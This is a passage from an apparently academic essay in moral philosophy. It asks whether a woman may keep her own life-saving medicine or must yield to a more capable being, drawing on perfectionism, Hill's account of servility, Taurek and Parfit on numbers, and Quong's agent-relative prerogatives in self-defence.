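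On such a view, excellence is an agent-neutral good, like relief from pain. Suppose we could measure it in units, and a year of study with a great teacher would add 5 units to the woman's development or 200 to the being's. If the theory extends beyond humans, she should let the being have the place. She may keep it only if she would gain more from it than the being would, or if she can manage her own development so much more easily than the being's that she does more good by focusing on her own.

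Hurka makes a strong point against her, which is that if what matters is that people develop the capacities that make them human, it's hard to see why a woman's own development should matter more to her than anyone else's. Her capacity to reason isn't a better example of human reason because it is hers. When Sidgwick claimed that no moralist would tell a person to sacrifice his own perfection for the perfection of others, he meant moral virtue, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* explains. The woman would lose the years in which she would have finished her book if she gave away her medicine, but she wouldn't become less virtuous, so Sidgwick's claim doesn't support her keeping it.

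Her case is stronger if her good consists in succeeding at worthwhile things rather than in developing human nature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that each person may then have an agent-relative interest in leading a successful life, and that success may require only enough friendship, knowledge and so on, not the greatest possible amount. This fits a limited prerogative quite well, because the interest is in *her* life going well and she can be satisfied before she has taken everything. However, the agent-relative interest is an extra assumption, and it is what step 4 was supposed to establish.

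Perfectionism can also be worse for her than utilitarianism is. Some perfectionists give each unit of excellence more weight the higher the level at which it is gained. Suppose, for example, that the value of a life is the square of its level. If the woman is at 90 and the being at 1,000, the being is about eleven times as excellent, but its life is worth more than 120 times as much as hers. A perfectionist can avoid this by giving every unit the same weight, so that going from 9 to 10 matters as much as going from 99 to 100. That is fairer to her, though the being still takes priority whenever it gains more units than she loses.

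Spinoza held that the most important goods, such as understanding, are not competitive, because one person's grasp of a proof takes nothing away from anyone else's. If so, a more capable being could understand far more than the woman without diminishing her understanding. They would conflict only over what both need in order to think at all, such as food, time and medicine.

### Nietzsche's exemplars

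In *Schopenhauer as Educator* (1874), Friedrich Nietzsche seems to argue both for becoming oneself and for living for someone greater. He opens by complaining that people are unique but hide behind custom out of laziness. He tells the reader that nobody else can build the bridge on which you have to cross the river of life. But later he asks how an individual life can have the highest value, and answers that it can by "living for the good of the rarest and most valuable exemplars".

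John Rawls took the second passage at face value. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), as *Nietzsche's Cultural Elitism* (2024) relates, he used Nietzsche as an extreme example of the view that institutions should maximise cultural achievement. To argue against that view, Rawls imagines people choosing principles for their society without knowing their own talents or aims. They would reject it because they would have no agreed standard of excellence, and each would risk having to give up her freedom for somebody else's idea of greatness. This is an objection to perfectionism as a principle of justice, but it doesn't show that a person who recognises greatness in another has no reason to serve it.

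In 1990 Stanley Cavell, drawing on work by his student James Conant, argued that Rawls had misread the essay. On their reading, an exemplar is someone whose life shows the reader what she could still become and makes her ashamed of having settled for less, not someone for whom others should sacrifice themselves. A young pianist who hears a great recital and goes home to practise is living for an exemplar in this sense. She would not be if she gave up the piano to work as the virtuoso's assistant. Vaccari (2010), in *The perfectionist dimension in Friedrich Nietzsches's critique of morality*, supports Conant, objecting that the elitist reading can't explain the special role Nietzsche gives great artists and philosophers as educators.

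Parts of the essay support Cavell's reading and parts support Rawls's. Nietzsche gives everyone the task of promoting the philosopher, the artist and the saint "within us and without us". "Within us" supports Cavell, since it makes greatness something for each reader to attain. "Without us" supports Rawls, and so does a comparison with animal and plant species, whose goal Nietzsche finds in a few higher specimens and not in the welfare of the majority. That comparison is hard to read as advice about one's own education.

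Hurka goes further than Rawls in *Nietzsche como um filósofo perfeccionista* (2022), attributing to Nietzsche a "maximax" consequentialism, on which everyone should aim to make the best individuals as excellent as possible. On a strict version, raising the being from 1,000 units to 1,001 would justify taking everything the woman has, because her level never affects the result. But *Nietzsche as perfectionist* (2018) argues that the texts don't support Hurka's reading, and that Nietzsche presents perfectionism as the outlook of a "noble type" of person, not as a goal for everybody.

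Even if Rawls is right about the essay, Nietzsche's argument differs from Godwin's. Nietzsche asks how the reader's own life can be worth most to her and recommends serving the exemplar, but he doesn't say she owes the exemplar that service. A reader who has already found a better use for her life can therefore disagree with him without claiming any special permission.

### Ninety out of a hundred

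The numbers so far measure how much excellence each being attains, but not how much it could attain. Suppose the woman realises 90 of a possible 100 units, while the being realises 1,000 of a possible 10,000.

| | Units realised | Units possible | Share of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 90 | 100 | 90% |
| Being | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10% |

The being is about eleven times better off on an absolute measure, but the woman is nine times better off relative to capacity, because she has made nearly all she could of her life and the being has hardly begun. The notes to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry assume that only the level a person attains counts, however far she had to go to reach it. But Hurka, also writing about perfectionism, thinks that someone with extraordinary gifts who stops at a modest level falls short of what perfectionism requires, even if she has achieved more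 than most.

Who should get the medicine depends greatly on whether self-actualisation is measured in absolute or relative terms. Suppose the figures describe what each of them will realise from now on with the medicine, and that either will die without it. In absolute terms, the being would lose 1,000 units and the woman 90, so on Scheffler's theory she may refuse only if her multiplier is more than about 11. In relative terms, she would lose 90 percentage points and the being 10, so she has the stronger claim even from the impartial standpoint and needs no prerogative.

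The relative measure also limits what any one being can lose. Even a mind that would realise all of its potential million units would lose only 100 points, so the woman could refuse it with a multiplier of just over 1.1. But two neighbours who would each lose 80 points would lose 160 together, so the same multiplier wouldn't allow her to let them both die. Unlike a cap on required sacrifice, the relative measure can therefore distinguish these cases.

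Unfortunately, it also means she could lose out to creatures with much smaller capacities. A snail that would go on to live a perfect snail's life has 100 points at stake, ten more than she has. If nothing else mattered, an impartialist would have to give the snail the medicine. One could avoid this by giving more weight to beings of higher moral status, but then a being of higher status than hers could claim more weight than she gets.

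Measuring achievement as a share of capacity can also make an injury look like a benefit. If a drug shrank the woman's capacity from 100 units to 90 without changing her achievements, her score would rise from 90 per cent to 100. One way to avoid this is to set the maximum by what is normal for her kind. This fits the idea, discussed in *Prudential Perfectionism*, that the good for any creature is to flourish as the kind of creature it is. The drug would then not raise her score, because the human maximum would stay the same. This works less well for a being that is the only one of its kind, since it has no norm apart from its own capacity.

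The relative measure does not always favour the woman either. At 10 per cent, the being is worse off than she is on this measure, so someone who prioritises the worse-off might give it the place with the great teacher. On the absolute measure, the same person would give her the place because she is worse off.

The absolute measure seems to concern how much good a life contains, and the relative one how fully its owner has used what she had. A schoolgirl who gets nearly everything right in an easy exam has done well, but she may know less than a student who fails a hard one. The absolute measure seems better for judging who would lose more good by dying, though it's doubtful that a woman's friendships and a being's symphonies could be put on one scale. Neither measure gives the woman a reason to prefer herself *because* the life is hers, since a stranger deciding who should get the medicine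 could use either one and would get the same answer as she does.

### Pastimes and callings

Self-actualisation gives the woman a better reason to keep some things than others. If the being wants the six years she needs to finish her village history, she can reply that nobody else can do this work as part of her life. That reply is much weaker for a third evening of television. Price's principle would let her keep the evening if the being would gain no more from it than she would, but self-actualisation supports keeping it only as far as she needs the rest to develop her capacities. In this respect, the argument resembles Williams's defence of ground projects.

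The medicine is easier to defend than the television, because she can't do anything else unless she stays alive. But the argument protects people unequally. An old man who has finished his life's work and wants only to sit in his garden has fewer capacities left to develop than she does, yet it would be strange if he had much less right to his own medicine. Anyone who thinks he may keep his on the same terms as she keeps hers needs a reason that doesn't depend on what he will do with the time he has left.

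Some people also fulfil themselves by serving others, or something greater than themselves. The Victorian philosopher T. H. Green thought that the good of others was a large part of one's own good, so that the two would not deeply conflict. Aristotle's self-lover will give up money, office and if necessary his life for his friends and his country, and would choose one year of noble living over many humdrum ones. Aristotle adds that he may even let a friend perform a fine action he could have performed himself, since causing the friend to act can be nobler than acting. A historian who hands her life's research to a more gifted colleague might be acting in this spirit.

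According to the psychologist Scott Barry Kaufman, Maslow's observations of people at work persuaded him that the workplace was a promising place to test his ideas about self-actualisation and improving the world. Someone whose calling is medicine or teaching develops herself through work that is also for other people. If she has found such a calling in looking after the being, her own good may give her a strong reason to hand over the dose.

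But it would be a reason for her. Her neighbour, who wants to finish building a boat, might not share it. White's argument also implies that the being may not decide what her calling is just because it is a better judge of talent. Mill allowed that people of genius see further than others, but denied that a strong man of genius may make the world do his bidding. He wrote, "All he can claim is, freedom to point out the way."

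## Self-respect and reasonable concern for oneself

Suppose the woman defers to the being on everything, not only the medicine. It chooses where she lives, what she reads and whom she sees, and she is content because she thinks its wishes matter and hers don't. Many people would say she lacks self-respect. If they are right, always deferring to a more capable being may be a moral fault.

### Hill's Deferential Wife

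*Servility and self-respect* (Hill, 1991) explains why it's hard to say what is wrong with servility. Servile people seem morally defective, but if they sacrifice only their own interests, nobody else seems entitled to complain. The essay, first published in 1973, describes three servile people, including the Uncle Tom and the Self-Deprecator. The Uncle Tom is a black man who always steps aside for white men and doesn't mind when they take jobs for which he is better qualified. The Self-Deprecator thinks his failings have cost him any right to decent treatment.

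Hill's Deferential Wife buys the clothes her husband prefers and invites the guests he wants to see. She moves to a new city so that he can have a better job, and thinks her own friendships insignificant by comparison. She seldom forms values of her own, and when she does, she ranks them below his. Hill rules out some innocent explanations. Her love for her husband doesn't by itself explain her conduct, and although she is happy, she doesn't defer to him in order to be happy or in return for getting her way about other things.

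Hill argues that servile people misunderstand their moral rights or place too little value on them. The Deferential Wife doesn't see that she has as much right to consideration as her husband does. The Self-Deprecator doesn't see that nobody has to earn basic rights. Another man might know that his neighbour has no right to insult him, but put up with the insults because he can't be bothered to object.

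Hill thinks it absurd to say that people can violate their own rights or owe themselves a debt of gratitude, so he draws on Kant to explain what is wrong with the Deferential Wife's attitude. Someone who respects morality should respect the rights it gives people, including her own. The wife's attitude therefore shows too little respect for morality, even if she harms only herself.

### Gifts, debts and servility

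Servility is a fault in a person's attitude to her rights, so the same act can be servile or not. If the woman knows the medicine is hers, wants to live, and gives it to the being anyway, she is making a gift, which is compatible with self-respect. If she hands it over because she thinks someone like her has no claim against a greater being, she is servile.

A strict impartialist would yield for a different reason. She gives the forty years she would lose the same weight as a stranger's, and yields because the being would lose a thousand. She isn't servile, since she doesn't think she matters less than anyone else. But if Godwin is right that we owe others whatever would do the most good, she has a duty to yield, so her sacrifice isn't a gift.

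Hill's argument therefore gives only limited support to someone who wants to refuse. Hill condemns yielding out of a belief that one has no claim, but impartialists can condemn that too. To show that the woman may keep the medicine, one has to show that her right to it holds against the being's greater need. Hill argues that people should respect the rights they have, but that doesn't establish whether she has this one.

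### Selfless people and moral saints

The philosopher Jean Hampton is suspicious even of sacrifices that people make out of love. In *Selflessness and the Loss of Self*, Hampton (1993) describes a housewife she calls Terry, who was pregnant with twins while looking after two unruly boys of three and five. Terry's husband worked long hours at a law firm, so she did nearly all the housework and became visibly exhausted. One twin died in the fourth month, and the other was born at six months with many medical problems. When Hampton blamed the husband, a friend replied that it was a good marriage and that women like Terry accept that they should do most of this work.

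Hampton uses the story to question the assumption that serving others to one's own detriment is generally admirable. She thinks people have a moral responsibility to look after their own needs and to develop a self of their own, and that they can neglect this responsibility without anybody noticing. In her epigraph, Kierkegaard contrasts losing oneself, which can happen very quietly, with losing a leg or five dollars.

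Terry isn't the best example here, because if exhaustion harmed her pregnancy, her selflessness was also bad for her children, and an impartialist would have told her to rest. Hampton's view differs from impartialism only when everyone else gains enough to make up for the selfless person's loss. In those cases, it gives the woman a strong reason not to spend her life serving the being. It is less helpful in deciding about the medicine, because someone with a firm sense of her own needs and values might still decide to die for another.

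In *Moral Saints*, Wolf (1982) questions whether anyone should want to be as morally good as possible. She defines a moral saint as someone whose every action is as morally good as it can be, and says she is glad that neither she nor the people she cares about most are saints. She points out that someone who spends every spare hour raising money for Oxfam has no time to play the oboe, read Victorian novels or improve their backhand.

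Wolf distinguishes a Loving Saint, who is happy when others are happy, from a Rational Saint, who sacrifices her own happiness out of duty. But Carbonell (2009) points out in *What Moral Saints Look Like* that most of Wolf's argument doesn't depend on this distinction. Wolf expects both saints to have much the same public personality, with the ordinary moral virtues developed so far that they leave little room for anything else.

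In *Saints* (1984), the philosopher Robert Adams replied that actual saints are nothing like this. He argues that people such as Francis of Assisi had joys that only saints can know, and that they were rarely dull. Adams seems right about Francis, but this doesn't refute Wolf, because Francis wasn't a saint in her sense. According to legend he preached to birds, which is hard to defend as the morally best use of his time.

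Wolf doesn't claim that a moral saint does anything wrong, so an impartialist can agree with her and add that morality sometimes requires us to be dull. Wolf's argument gives the woman a reason not to make constant yielding her ideal, but it doesn't settle whether she has a duty to yield, unless one also accepts Wolf's view that moral considerations don't always override others. Wolf is also judging whole lives, so her criticism isn't aimed at someone who plays the oboe for forty years and then gives away her medicine.

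### When deference is accurate

The people in Hill's examples are the moral equals of those they defer to. The Deferential Wife is servile because she wrongly thinks her husband's interests count for more than her own. But if the more capable being really does have a higher moral status, a woman who thinks its interests count for more than hers is correct, and Hill can't accuse her of misunderstanding her rights.

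Kant would deny that the being has higher moral standing than the woman because it reasons better, which is consistent with Buchanan's threshold. In *The Rationality of Valuing Oneself*, Stark (1997) interprets him as holding that to respect oneself is to regard oneself as equal in moral status to other persons. Kant says that a person can measure himself against every other rational being and value himself as an equal.

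Stark objects that philosophers who take this approach, basing our special status on a capacity such as reason, usually assume that the capacity confers that status without explaining why. It isn't obvious why being able to deliberate about one's ends should make one a morally "higher" being. If Stark is right, the woman can't prove her equality by pointing out that she can reason. But the being would also have to explain why reasoning confers moral status before it could prove its superiority by pointing out that it reasons better.

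Stark also rejects Kant's view that people who think too little of themselves must be ingratiating themselves with someone or deceiving themselves. Kant thought any rational person who reflected would recognise her own worth. Stark replies that the Deferential Wife may be sincere. If her upbringing has made inferiority part of her idea of what a wife is, reflection alone may not correct it. For the same reason, if the woman has grown up under the being's rule, her conviction that it outranks her would be poor evidence that it does.

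Even if she is right and its interests count three times as much as hers, she would be wrong to defer to it on everything. If she would lose 10 units by moving to another city and the being would gain 2, its gain counts as only 6, which is less than her loss, so she should stay. The Deferential Wife treats her own preferences as though they counted for almost nothing. It would be a mistake to defer that much even to a being of higher status, as long as the woman has some status of her own.

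Another objection to constant deference applies regardless of the being's rank. In *Ghost-Written Lives*, the philosopher Michael Garnett describes practical deference as a disposition to treat certain people's desires as weighty reasons to act, whatever those desires are. He distinguishes this from deferring to experts. If the being understands the woman's illness better than she does, she can follow its advice without being ruled by it, because she is relying on its knowledge to get well. But its will governs her life if she moves house just because it wants her to, and would have moved anywhere else it wanted.

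Garnett accepts that a person may freely choose such a relationship, but the life that person chooses has less autonomy. Andrea Westlund adds in her dissertation, *Selflessness and Responsibility for Self* (2001), that extreme deference undermines a person's responsibility for herself, which Westlund understands as a readiness to answer to others for what she does. Someone who can only reply "because it wanted me to" isn't really answering. These are good objections to turning one's whole life over to a superior, but they hardly apply to giving way once, after thinking it through.

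Hill later considered a kind of self-respect that consists in living by one's own standards. A historian who refuses to invent sources fails to respect herself in this sense if she invents some to please the being, however far above her it is. So Hill's work gives a person of lower status reasons not to grovel or abandon her principles, but it doesn't give her a reason to keep the medicine. If the being has more years to lose and each of them counts for more, a self-respecting woman can admit that its claim is stronger, and she still needs a prerogative to justify refusing.

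### Self-respect without egoism

She can refuse without accepting egoism. Sidgwick, who took egoism more seriously than most utilitarians do, thought it reasonable to aim at the greatest happiness overall, but also reasonable for each person to aim at her own greatest happiness, because the difference between oneself and everyone else is real and important. He could find no way to decide between the two aims when they conflict, a problem he called the dualism of practical reason.

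Worsnip explains in *Eliminating Prudential Reasons* that Sidgwick treated utilitarianism and egoism as complete theories of what to do, not as two sets of reasons to weigh against each other. At most one of them could therefore be true, and Sidgwick concluded that his book had ended in failure. On this reading, the woman makes a mistake by keeping the medicine if utilitarianism is true, and by giving it away if egoism is true, at least if she would be happier alive. She isn't free to do either just because she doesn't know which theory to believe.

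Parfit's later view is closer to a permission. He held that we may give our own well-being the same weight as other people's or more, but not less. On this view, the woman may keep her medicine or give it to the being, but she may not give it to a stranger who would lose less without it than she would. Worsnip reasonably asks why she may add weight to her own well-being but not to someone else's. This question doesn't arise on Lazar's account, because she may set her own loss aside.

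The novelist Ayn Rand went much further in *The Virtue of Selfishness* (1964). She held that each person should live for his own sake, neither sacrificing himself to others nor sacrificing others to himself. She thought it was right to rescue a stranger only when the danger to oneself was minimal, and she believed only a lack of self-esteem could lead someone to value a stranger's life as highly as their own. By that standard, the woman would be wrong to die for the being unless she loved it so much that life without it would be unbearable.

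Rand argued that only living things can have values, because only they face the alternative of life or death, and that each living thing's own life is therefore its highest value. The standard objection, which Nozick pressed in 1971, is that even if one must be alive to value anything, it doesn't follow that one should value life most, let alone one's *own* life. If Hill is right, Rand's remark about self-esteem is also mistaken, because self-respect requires the woman to think that she matters as much as a stranger, not more.

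### Is there a special reason to look after oneself?

Worsnip argues that there are no prudential reasons, meaning reasons to promote one's own well-being that come neither from morality nor from what one cares about. He thinks that most philosophers who reject egoism haven't rejected it thoroughly enough, because they still believe in such reasons. If he is right, the woman can't defend keeping her medicine by saying that her own good gives her an extra reason just because it is hers.

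Worsnip's main argument is that prudential reasons would require people to favour themselves. Suppose the woman's 50 units count as 50 from the moral point of view, and a prudential reason adds 20 more, regardless of what she wants. She would then be making a mistake if she gave the medicine to a stranger who would otherwise lose 60. Worsnip finds this implausible. He thinks she may give her own good extra weight if she cares about it, but makes no mistake if she cares more about something else.

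Worsnip compares our own well-being with other things we care about. A father walks for twenty minutes through wind and rain to buy his daughter a hot chocolate. He has no duty to do it, and her smile doesn't make up for the soaking, but it's reasonable because he cares about making her happy. If he cared more about staying dry that day, staying at home would be reasonable too. Worsnip says that people's aims give them reasons of this kind, and that our own well-being gives us extra reasons in the same way.

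He also argues that prudential reasons would be hard to weigh against moral ones. If someone has a moral reason to give money to charity and a prudential reason to spend it on a nice dinner, it isn't clear what could make one reason stronger than the other. His own view avoids this comparison. In his view, some moral obligations override our aims, and where there is no such obligation, morality "makes way" for them. If an act is good but not required, how much reason a person has to do it depends on how much she wants to do what is morally good. As Worsnip recognises, this argument is weaker than the first, because many philosophers think we have to weigh very different considerations against each other anyway.

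A defender of the permission can accept all of this, because the permission never required the woman to favour herself. Worsnip's first argument helps explain why she may give up the medicine. If she wants to live and finish her book, those aims give her reasons to keep it, and she may act on them unless morality requires her to give it up. The same reasoning would let her save the medicine for her daughter, so the permission is really to put what she cares about first, whether or not that is herself.

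But Worsnip leaves it to moral theory to determine whether morality allows her to favor herself in this case, and Godwin's theory never allows it. She still needs an argument like Lazar's or White's to show that the being's thousand years don't create an overriding obligation.

Some people may also care too little about themselves. If the woman were too depressed to mind whether she lived, none of her aims would give her a reason to keep the medicine. She could still be morally free to keep it, because on Worsnip's view that depends on what morality requires, not on what she wants. She might even have a moral reason to keep it. Worsnip suggests that a twenty-year-old who cares only about present pleasure may have a duty not to shorten her life, because her future self will want to see her grandchildren grow up. Similarly, the depressed woman may owe something to the person she would be once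 she recovered.

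## One's own survival against a greater loss

The woman already has the medicine, so she only has to keep it to stay alive. Her conduct would be harder to defend if she had to kill the being to stop it from killing her, and harder still if she had to steal the medicine from the being. Someone who puts her own survival first might do any of these things, but a reason that permits one may not permit the others.

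### David and his drug

In *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), the American philosopher Taurek imagines six people who will die without a drug. Five of them each need a fifth of the supply, and the sixth, David, needs all of it. Most people think that anyone who has the drug should give it to the five, unless there is something special about the case. Taurek would instead toss a coin, to give each of the six an even chance. He would do the same if the choice were between one person and fifty.

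One of Taurek's arguments supposes that David owns the drug. Someone might tell David that his death would be bad but the deaths of the five would be far worse. Taurek expects David to ask, "Worse for whom?" For each of the six, the worse outcome is his own death. David wouldn't expect any of the five to die for him, so why should they expect it of him? He only needs to think that his life is more important to him, not that he is more valuable than they are.

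Taurek adds that none of the five has a legitimate claim on David's drug, so the five together don't have one either. If they attacked David and took it, they would be murderers, and David and his friends could rightly fight them off.

Taurek won't add up the losses of the five because he looks at what each person would lose. When five people die, none of them suffers a loss five times as great, just as nobody in a crowd of people with mild headaches has a migraine. If a fire threatened six equally valuable objects, he would save five of them rather than one. But he cares about a person losing an arm because that person will miss it, and when five people each lose an arm, no one person bears all five losses.

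Parfit thought this was a mistake about what a sum of suffering is. A woman who has fifty headaches in a year suffers more than if she had one, and fifty people with one headache each suffer more in total than one person with one headache. The total can be larger even if nobody feels all of it. In *Innumerate Ethics* (1978), Parfit concluded that we save the larger number because we give each person equal weight. This seems right, and *Don't Count on Taurek* (2014) reports that even many opponents of consequentialism think scepticism about numbers goes too far.

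David can agree with Parfit that the numbers count and still keep his drug. Parfit says that a person may prefer the worse of two outcomes, without any moral failing, if the better one would require too great a sacrifice from him.

### From David's permission to everyone's

Taurek thinks that if David may save himself with his own drug, then a friend who owns the drug may save David with it. He extends this to people who aren't friends. If Ben may save his own arm rather than a stranger's life, then a passer-by who could save either without losing anything, and who has no special duties to Ben or the stranger, may also save Ben's arm and let the stranger die. Otherwise, Taurek argues, it would have to be wrong to take the same interest in Ben's welfare as Ben does.

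*Taurek's Three Arguments*, a set of teaching notes, reconstructs this as an argument about accomplices. If David may do something for himself, he may do it with a helper. If the two may save David together, the helper may do it alone. This is because a crime is a crime whether one person or several commit it, and the same should go for acts that aren't crimes.

Parfit replies that the permission is agent-relative. Ben may save *his own* arm, but a passer-by who saves Ben's arm isn't saving his own. The passer-by would lose nothing by saving the stranger's life instead, so he ought to save it. The accomplice argument fails for the same reason. David may keep his drug because of what he would lose by giving it up, and his helper wouldn't suffer that loss.

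Parfit also takes Taurek to believe that people needn't bear a minor pain to relieve a stranger's agony. Together with Taurek's principle, this would let a bystander relieve one stranger's minor pain and leave another in agony. Parfit knew of nobody else who accepted such a view. Parfit may be a little unfair to Taurek, who allows that someone facing a great agony might decently ask a stranger to bear a minor pain for him. But Taurek openly accepts the case of Ben's arm, which is bad enough.

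If Parfit is right, a pharmacist with one dose to give away doesn't share the woman's permission, just as a rescuer who was a stranger to the chambermaid didn't share hers. The pharmacist might have a permission of his own if he were the woman's husband because, as Parfit points out, losing someone we love is a terrible loss to us.

### One being instead of five

Parfit's view stays much the same if, instead of the five, a single being needs the whole supply and would lose a thousand years of life while the woman would lose forty. He thinks the priority we may give ourselves isn't absolute, since Ben may perhaps save his arm rather than a stranger's life but may not save his umbrella. He doesn't say where the limit is, which leaves the woman with the same difficulty as Scheffler's multiplier.

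Taurek's view has very different implications in this case. None of the five stands to lose more than David does, but the being stands to lose far more than the woman. If she asks "Worse for whom?", the being can answer that her refusal is worse for it, by 960 years. Taurek concedes that one person's loss may be so much greater than another's that the second person should prefer to bear his own. He would therefore let her refuse to die for a million ordinary people who each had as much to lose as she did, but he might require her to die for one such being.

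Unlike Scheffler's prerogative, Taurek's view gives a reason to treat one enormous loss differently from many ordinary ones, but that reason favours the more capable being.

He might still let her refuse, because the threshold he describes is high. He doesn't think anyone should give up an arm to save his life. He also measures a loss by what it means to the person who suffers it, and both the woman and the being would lose everything they have. But that can't be the whole measure, because a man of ninety-five with a week to live would also lose everything, and few people think he would lose as much as a child would.

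Taurek's remark about claims helps her more. If five people's need for David's drug doesn't give them a claim to it, it isn't obvious why one being's greater need should. Godwin would say that need always creates such a claim. Taurek gives no argument against this view and only states his conviction that David wrongs nobody.

### A being that is falling on her

The being might also threaten the woman's life without meaning to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells an example from Nozick in which the wind blows someone down a well while another person is trapped at the bottom. The faller will survive but will crush the trapped person, unless that person vaporises the faller with a ray gun. Philosophers call the faller a non-responsible threat.

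Many people think the person at the bottom may fire, but it is hard to say why. The usual justification for killing in self-defence is that the attacker is *liable* to defensive harm, meaning he has lost his normal right against it. If Albert tries to murder Betty for her inheritance, she doesn't wrong him by killing him. But the faller has done nothing to lose his rights, since he is no more responsible for where he lands than a boulder would be.

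In Public Ethics Radio's *Episode 21, Jon Quong on Self-Defense* (2012), the philosopher Jonathan Quong gives a different justification. He thinks the faller still has his right to life, but the person below may infringe it because people must have some moral freedom to give their own lives more weight than those lives have from an impersonal standpoint. He thinks this freedom, called an agent-centred prerogative, extends to killing.

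Quong defends the idea further in *Agent-Relative Prerogatives to Do Harm* (2016). One of his arguments starts from a famous case in which most people agree that someone may do something that results in the death of an innocent, non-liable person, even though the outcome isn't better. He argues that deliberately killing a non-liable person in self-defence can be relevantly similar.

The standard objection to such a prerogative is that it permits too much. *The Scope of the Means Principle*, a paper on Quong's 2020 book *The Morality of Defensive Force*, puts it as a question: "where does the carnage end?" If the woman may kill an innocent faller to save herself, perhaps she may also grab a passer-by as a shield against a bullet.

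Quong says she may not, and draws on a distinction from the philosopher Warren Quinn. Killing the faller is *eliminative*, because she would be safe if he weren't there, so she keeps only what she would have had without him. Killing the passer-by is *opportunistic*, because without his body she would have no shield. Under Quong's means principle, it is wrong to harm someone by using his body, or anything else to which he has a rightful prior claim, unless he has consented to the harm or has a duty to bear it. The test is whether her act could still succeed if the person she harms and his property were absent.

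Quong's prerogative therefore lets a threatened person give her own life extra weight, up to some limit, and so fire at a falling being that has more to lose than she does. It also still protects the passer-by, and neither version of Scheffler's prerogative does both.

### Quong's critics

McMahan thinks it would be wrong for the person at the bottom of the well to fire at the falling man. The falling man isn't acting, so his fall is neither permissible nor impermissible. The person below therefore isn't responding to a wrongful threat and has no justification for killing an innocent man.

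Lang (2017), in *What Follows from Defensive Non-Liability?*, finds this unconvincing. A stone rolling towards a man isn't acting impermissibly either, yet nobody doubts that the man may blow it up. The faller, unlike the stone, matters morally, but Lang says the person at the bottom of the well matters too, so this difference only produces a tie. He breaks the tie in her favour because she has done nothing to make herself liable, and the faller has no permission to crush her.

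On this account, she may defend herself without giving her own life extra weight. But Lang also has to explain why she may not kill bystanders. In another of his examples, Jules is running from a murderer and can escape only across a rope bridge that will hold one person, and Catherine is already on it. Lang answers that the faller, unlike an innocent bystander, threatens somebody. That is true, but the faller is no more to blame than Catherine, so the answer comes close to restating the distinction instead of explaining it.

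Catherine is a problem for Quong as well. If she weren't there, Jules could cross, so shaking her off the bridge looks eliminative. The means principle protects her only if she has a prior claim to her place on the bridge. That seems reasonable to say, but then we can't use the principle to determine whom Jules may kill until we know who is entitled to what.

Other critics attack the distinction directly. As Ross describes it, Quong's idea is that we use bystanders as tools for survival, whereas we simply eliminate threats. The critics object that we have no reason to think opportunistic killings are generally worse than eliminative ones. The objection has some force, since the victim dies either way. But if we gave up the distinction, we would have to say either that the woman may use the passer-by as a shield or that she must let the faller crush her, and both conclusions are hard to accept.

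*The Scope of the Means Principle* accepts that using people is especially wrong but disputes Quong's account of what counts as using them. Suppose a runaway trolley is about to paralyse five people. Billy has slipped on the ice and is sliding into its path, where his body would slow it enough to save them. Sarah could easily pull him back, but she lets him slide so that his body will slow the trolley. Letting him slide for this reason seems as bad as pushing him into its path.

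Quong's principle covers a failure to save someone only if that person already had a right to be saved. Billy doesn't seem to have one. If a different trolley threatened him and Sarah could stop only one of the two, she would be allowed to save the five instead. So letting him slide must be wrong because it uses him. The paper concludes that our rights depend partly on the means principle, whereas Quong derives the scope of the principle from our rights.

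None of this shows that it is wrong for the woman to fire at a being that is falling on her, but it makes it less clear which other killings she must refrain from.

### If the attacker has a higher status

Suppose the falling being has a higher moral status, so that its interests count three times as much as hers. If each would lose 50 units of well-being, its loss counts as 150, and she may fire if she can multiply her own loss by 10. If it would lose a thousand years and she would lose forty, its loss counts as 3,000, and she needs a multiplier of 75. This also assumes that she may give her life as much extra weight when she kills as when she declines to help, which seems too generous. Quong's prerogative may therefore permit her to fire when the difference in status is modest, but not when it is large and the other being would also live much longer.

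Lang notes that the philosopher Michael Otsuka appeals to differences in moral status to explain why people may kill some non-responsible threats, such as a grizzly bear. That explanation would be dangerous for the woman if the being ranked as far above her as she ranks above the bear. Lang doubts that it is the best explanation, and his own is better for her. It depends on whether she has made herself liable and whether the being may crush her. Rank doesn't directly matter, just as an archbishop's rank gives him no more right to fall on a chambermaid than she has to fall on him.

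If the being attacks the woman deliberately, she can usually appeal to liability instead. Christie (2022) discusses what Quong calls the moral status account of liability. On this account, roughly, attackers become liable by wrongly treating others as if they had fewer rights than they do. "Status" here means having those rights. So if the woman has a right to life, and the being tries to kill her because it thinks humans have no such right, it is liable however far above her it ranks.

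The being's longer life would also matter much less in that case. Betty may shoot Albert even if he is twenty and she is eighty. The being's rank would protect it only if Betty's lower rank meant that she had no right to life. Agar feared this might happen in a world with post-persons, but Douglas doubted it.

### Taking the being's medicine

Now suppose that the only dose belongs to the being, which will die without it, and the woman can save herself by stealing it. Most people who defend keeping one's own medicine, or shooting the faller, would not defend this theft. Her plan can't work unless the being's property is there for her to use, so the means principle forbids it, just as it forbids the five from attacking David.

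As Kagan's rich uncle example showed, the prerogative alone doesn't rule out such harm. To rule it out, defenders of the prerogative must add an agent-centred restriction on harming others by taking what is theirs. The being then has a right to its medicine, and she has a duty not to take it.

They also need an account of who owns what. *The Scope of the Means Principle* argues that this can't be settled before the theory of harm, because whether someone's ownership is just may depend on what it would forbid other people to do. Suppose the being has bought every dose in the world. If it has ten thousand and needs only one, stealing a spare doesn't harm it, so the means principle doesn't protect the spare. But if it has exactly as many doses as it will need over the next thousand years, each theft may shorten its life, while dozens of people may die if it keeps them all. It is hard to believe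 that a just system of property would allow that.

*Shouldn't it matter to the victim?* raises a more basic objection to the distinction between keeping and taking. It argues that the difference between doing harm and allowing it isn't important to potential victims in the right way. The being dies whether the woman keeps her own dose or steals the being's, and as it is dying, it may not care which she did.

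The being might have cared a good deal beforehand, though. If anyone who needs its medicine may take it, the being can't rely on having any. This is a good reason to want a general rule against theft, but a consequentialist can accept that reason too, and would break the rule when enough was at stake. The objection therefore has some force.

However, this is a poor argument for letting the woman steal. If keeping and taking don't differ in any important way, then whatever lets her take the being's medicine also lets the being take hers.

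### When both have the permission

If everyone may put their own survival first, the being may do so too. Suppose the medicine is on a table between her and the being and belongs to neither. Either may grab it first without wronging the other, though in practice the being will get it because it is more capable.

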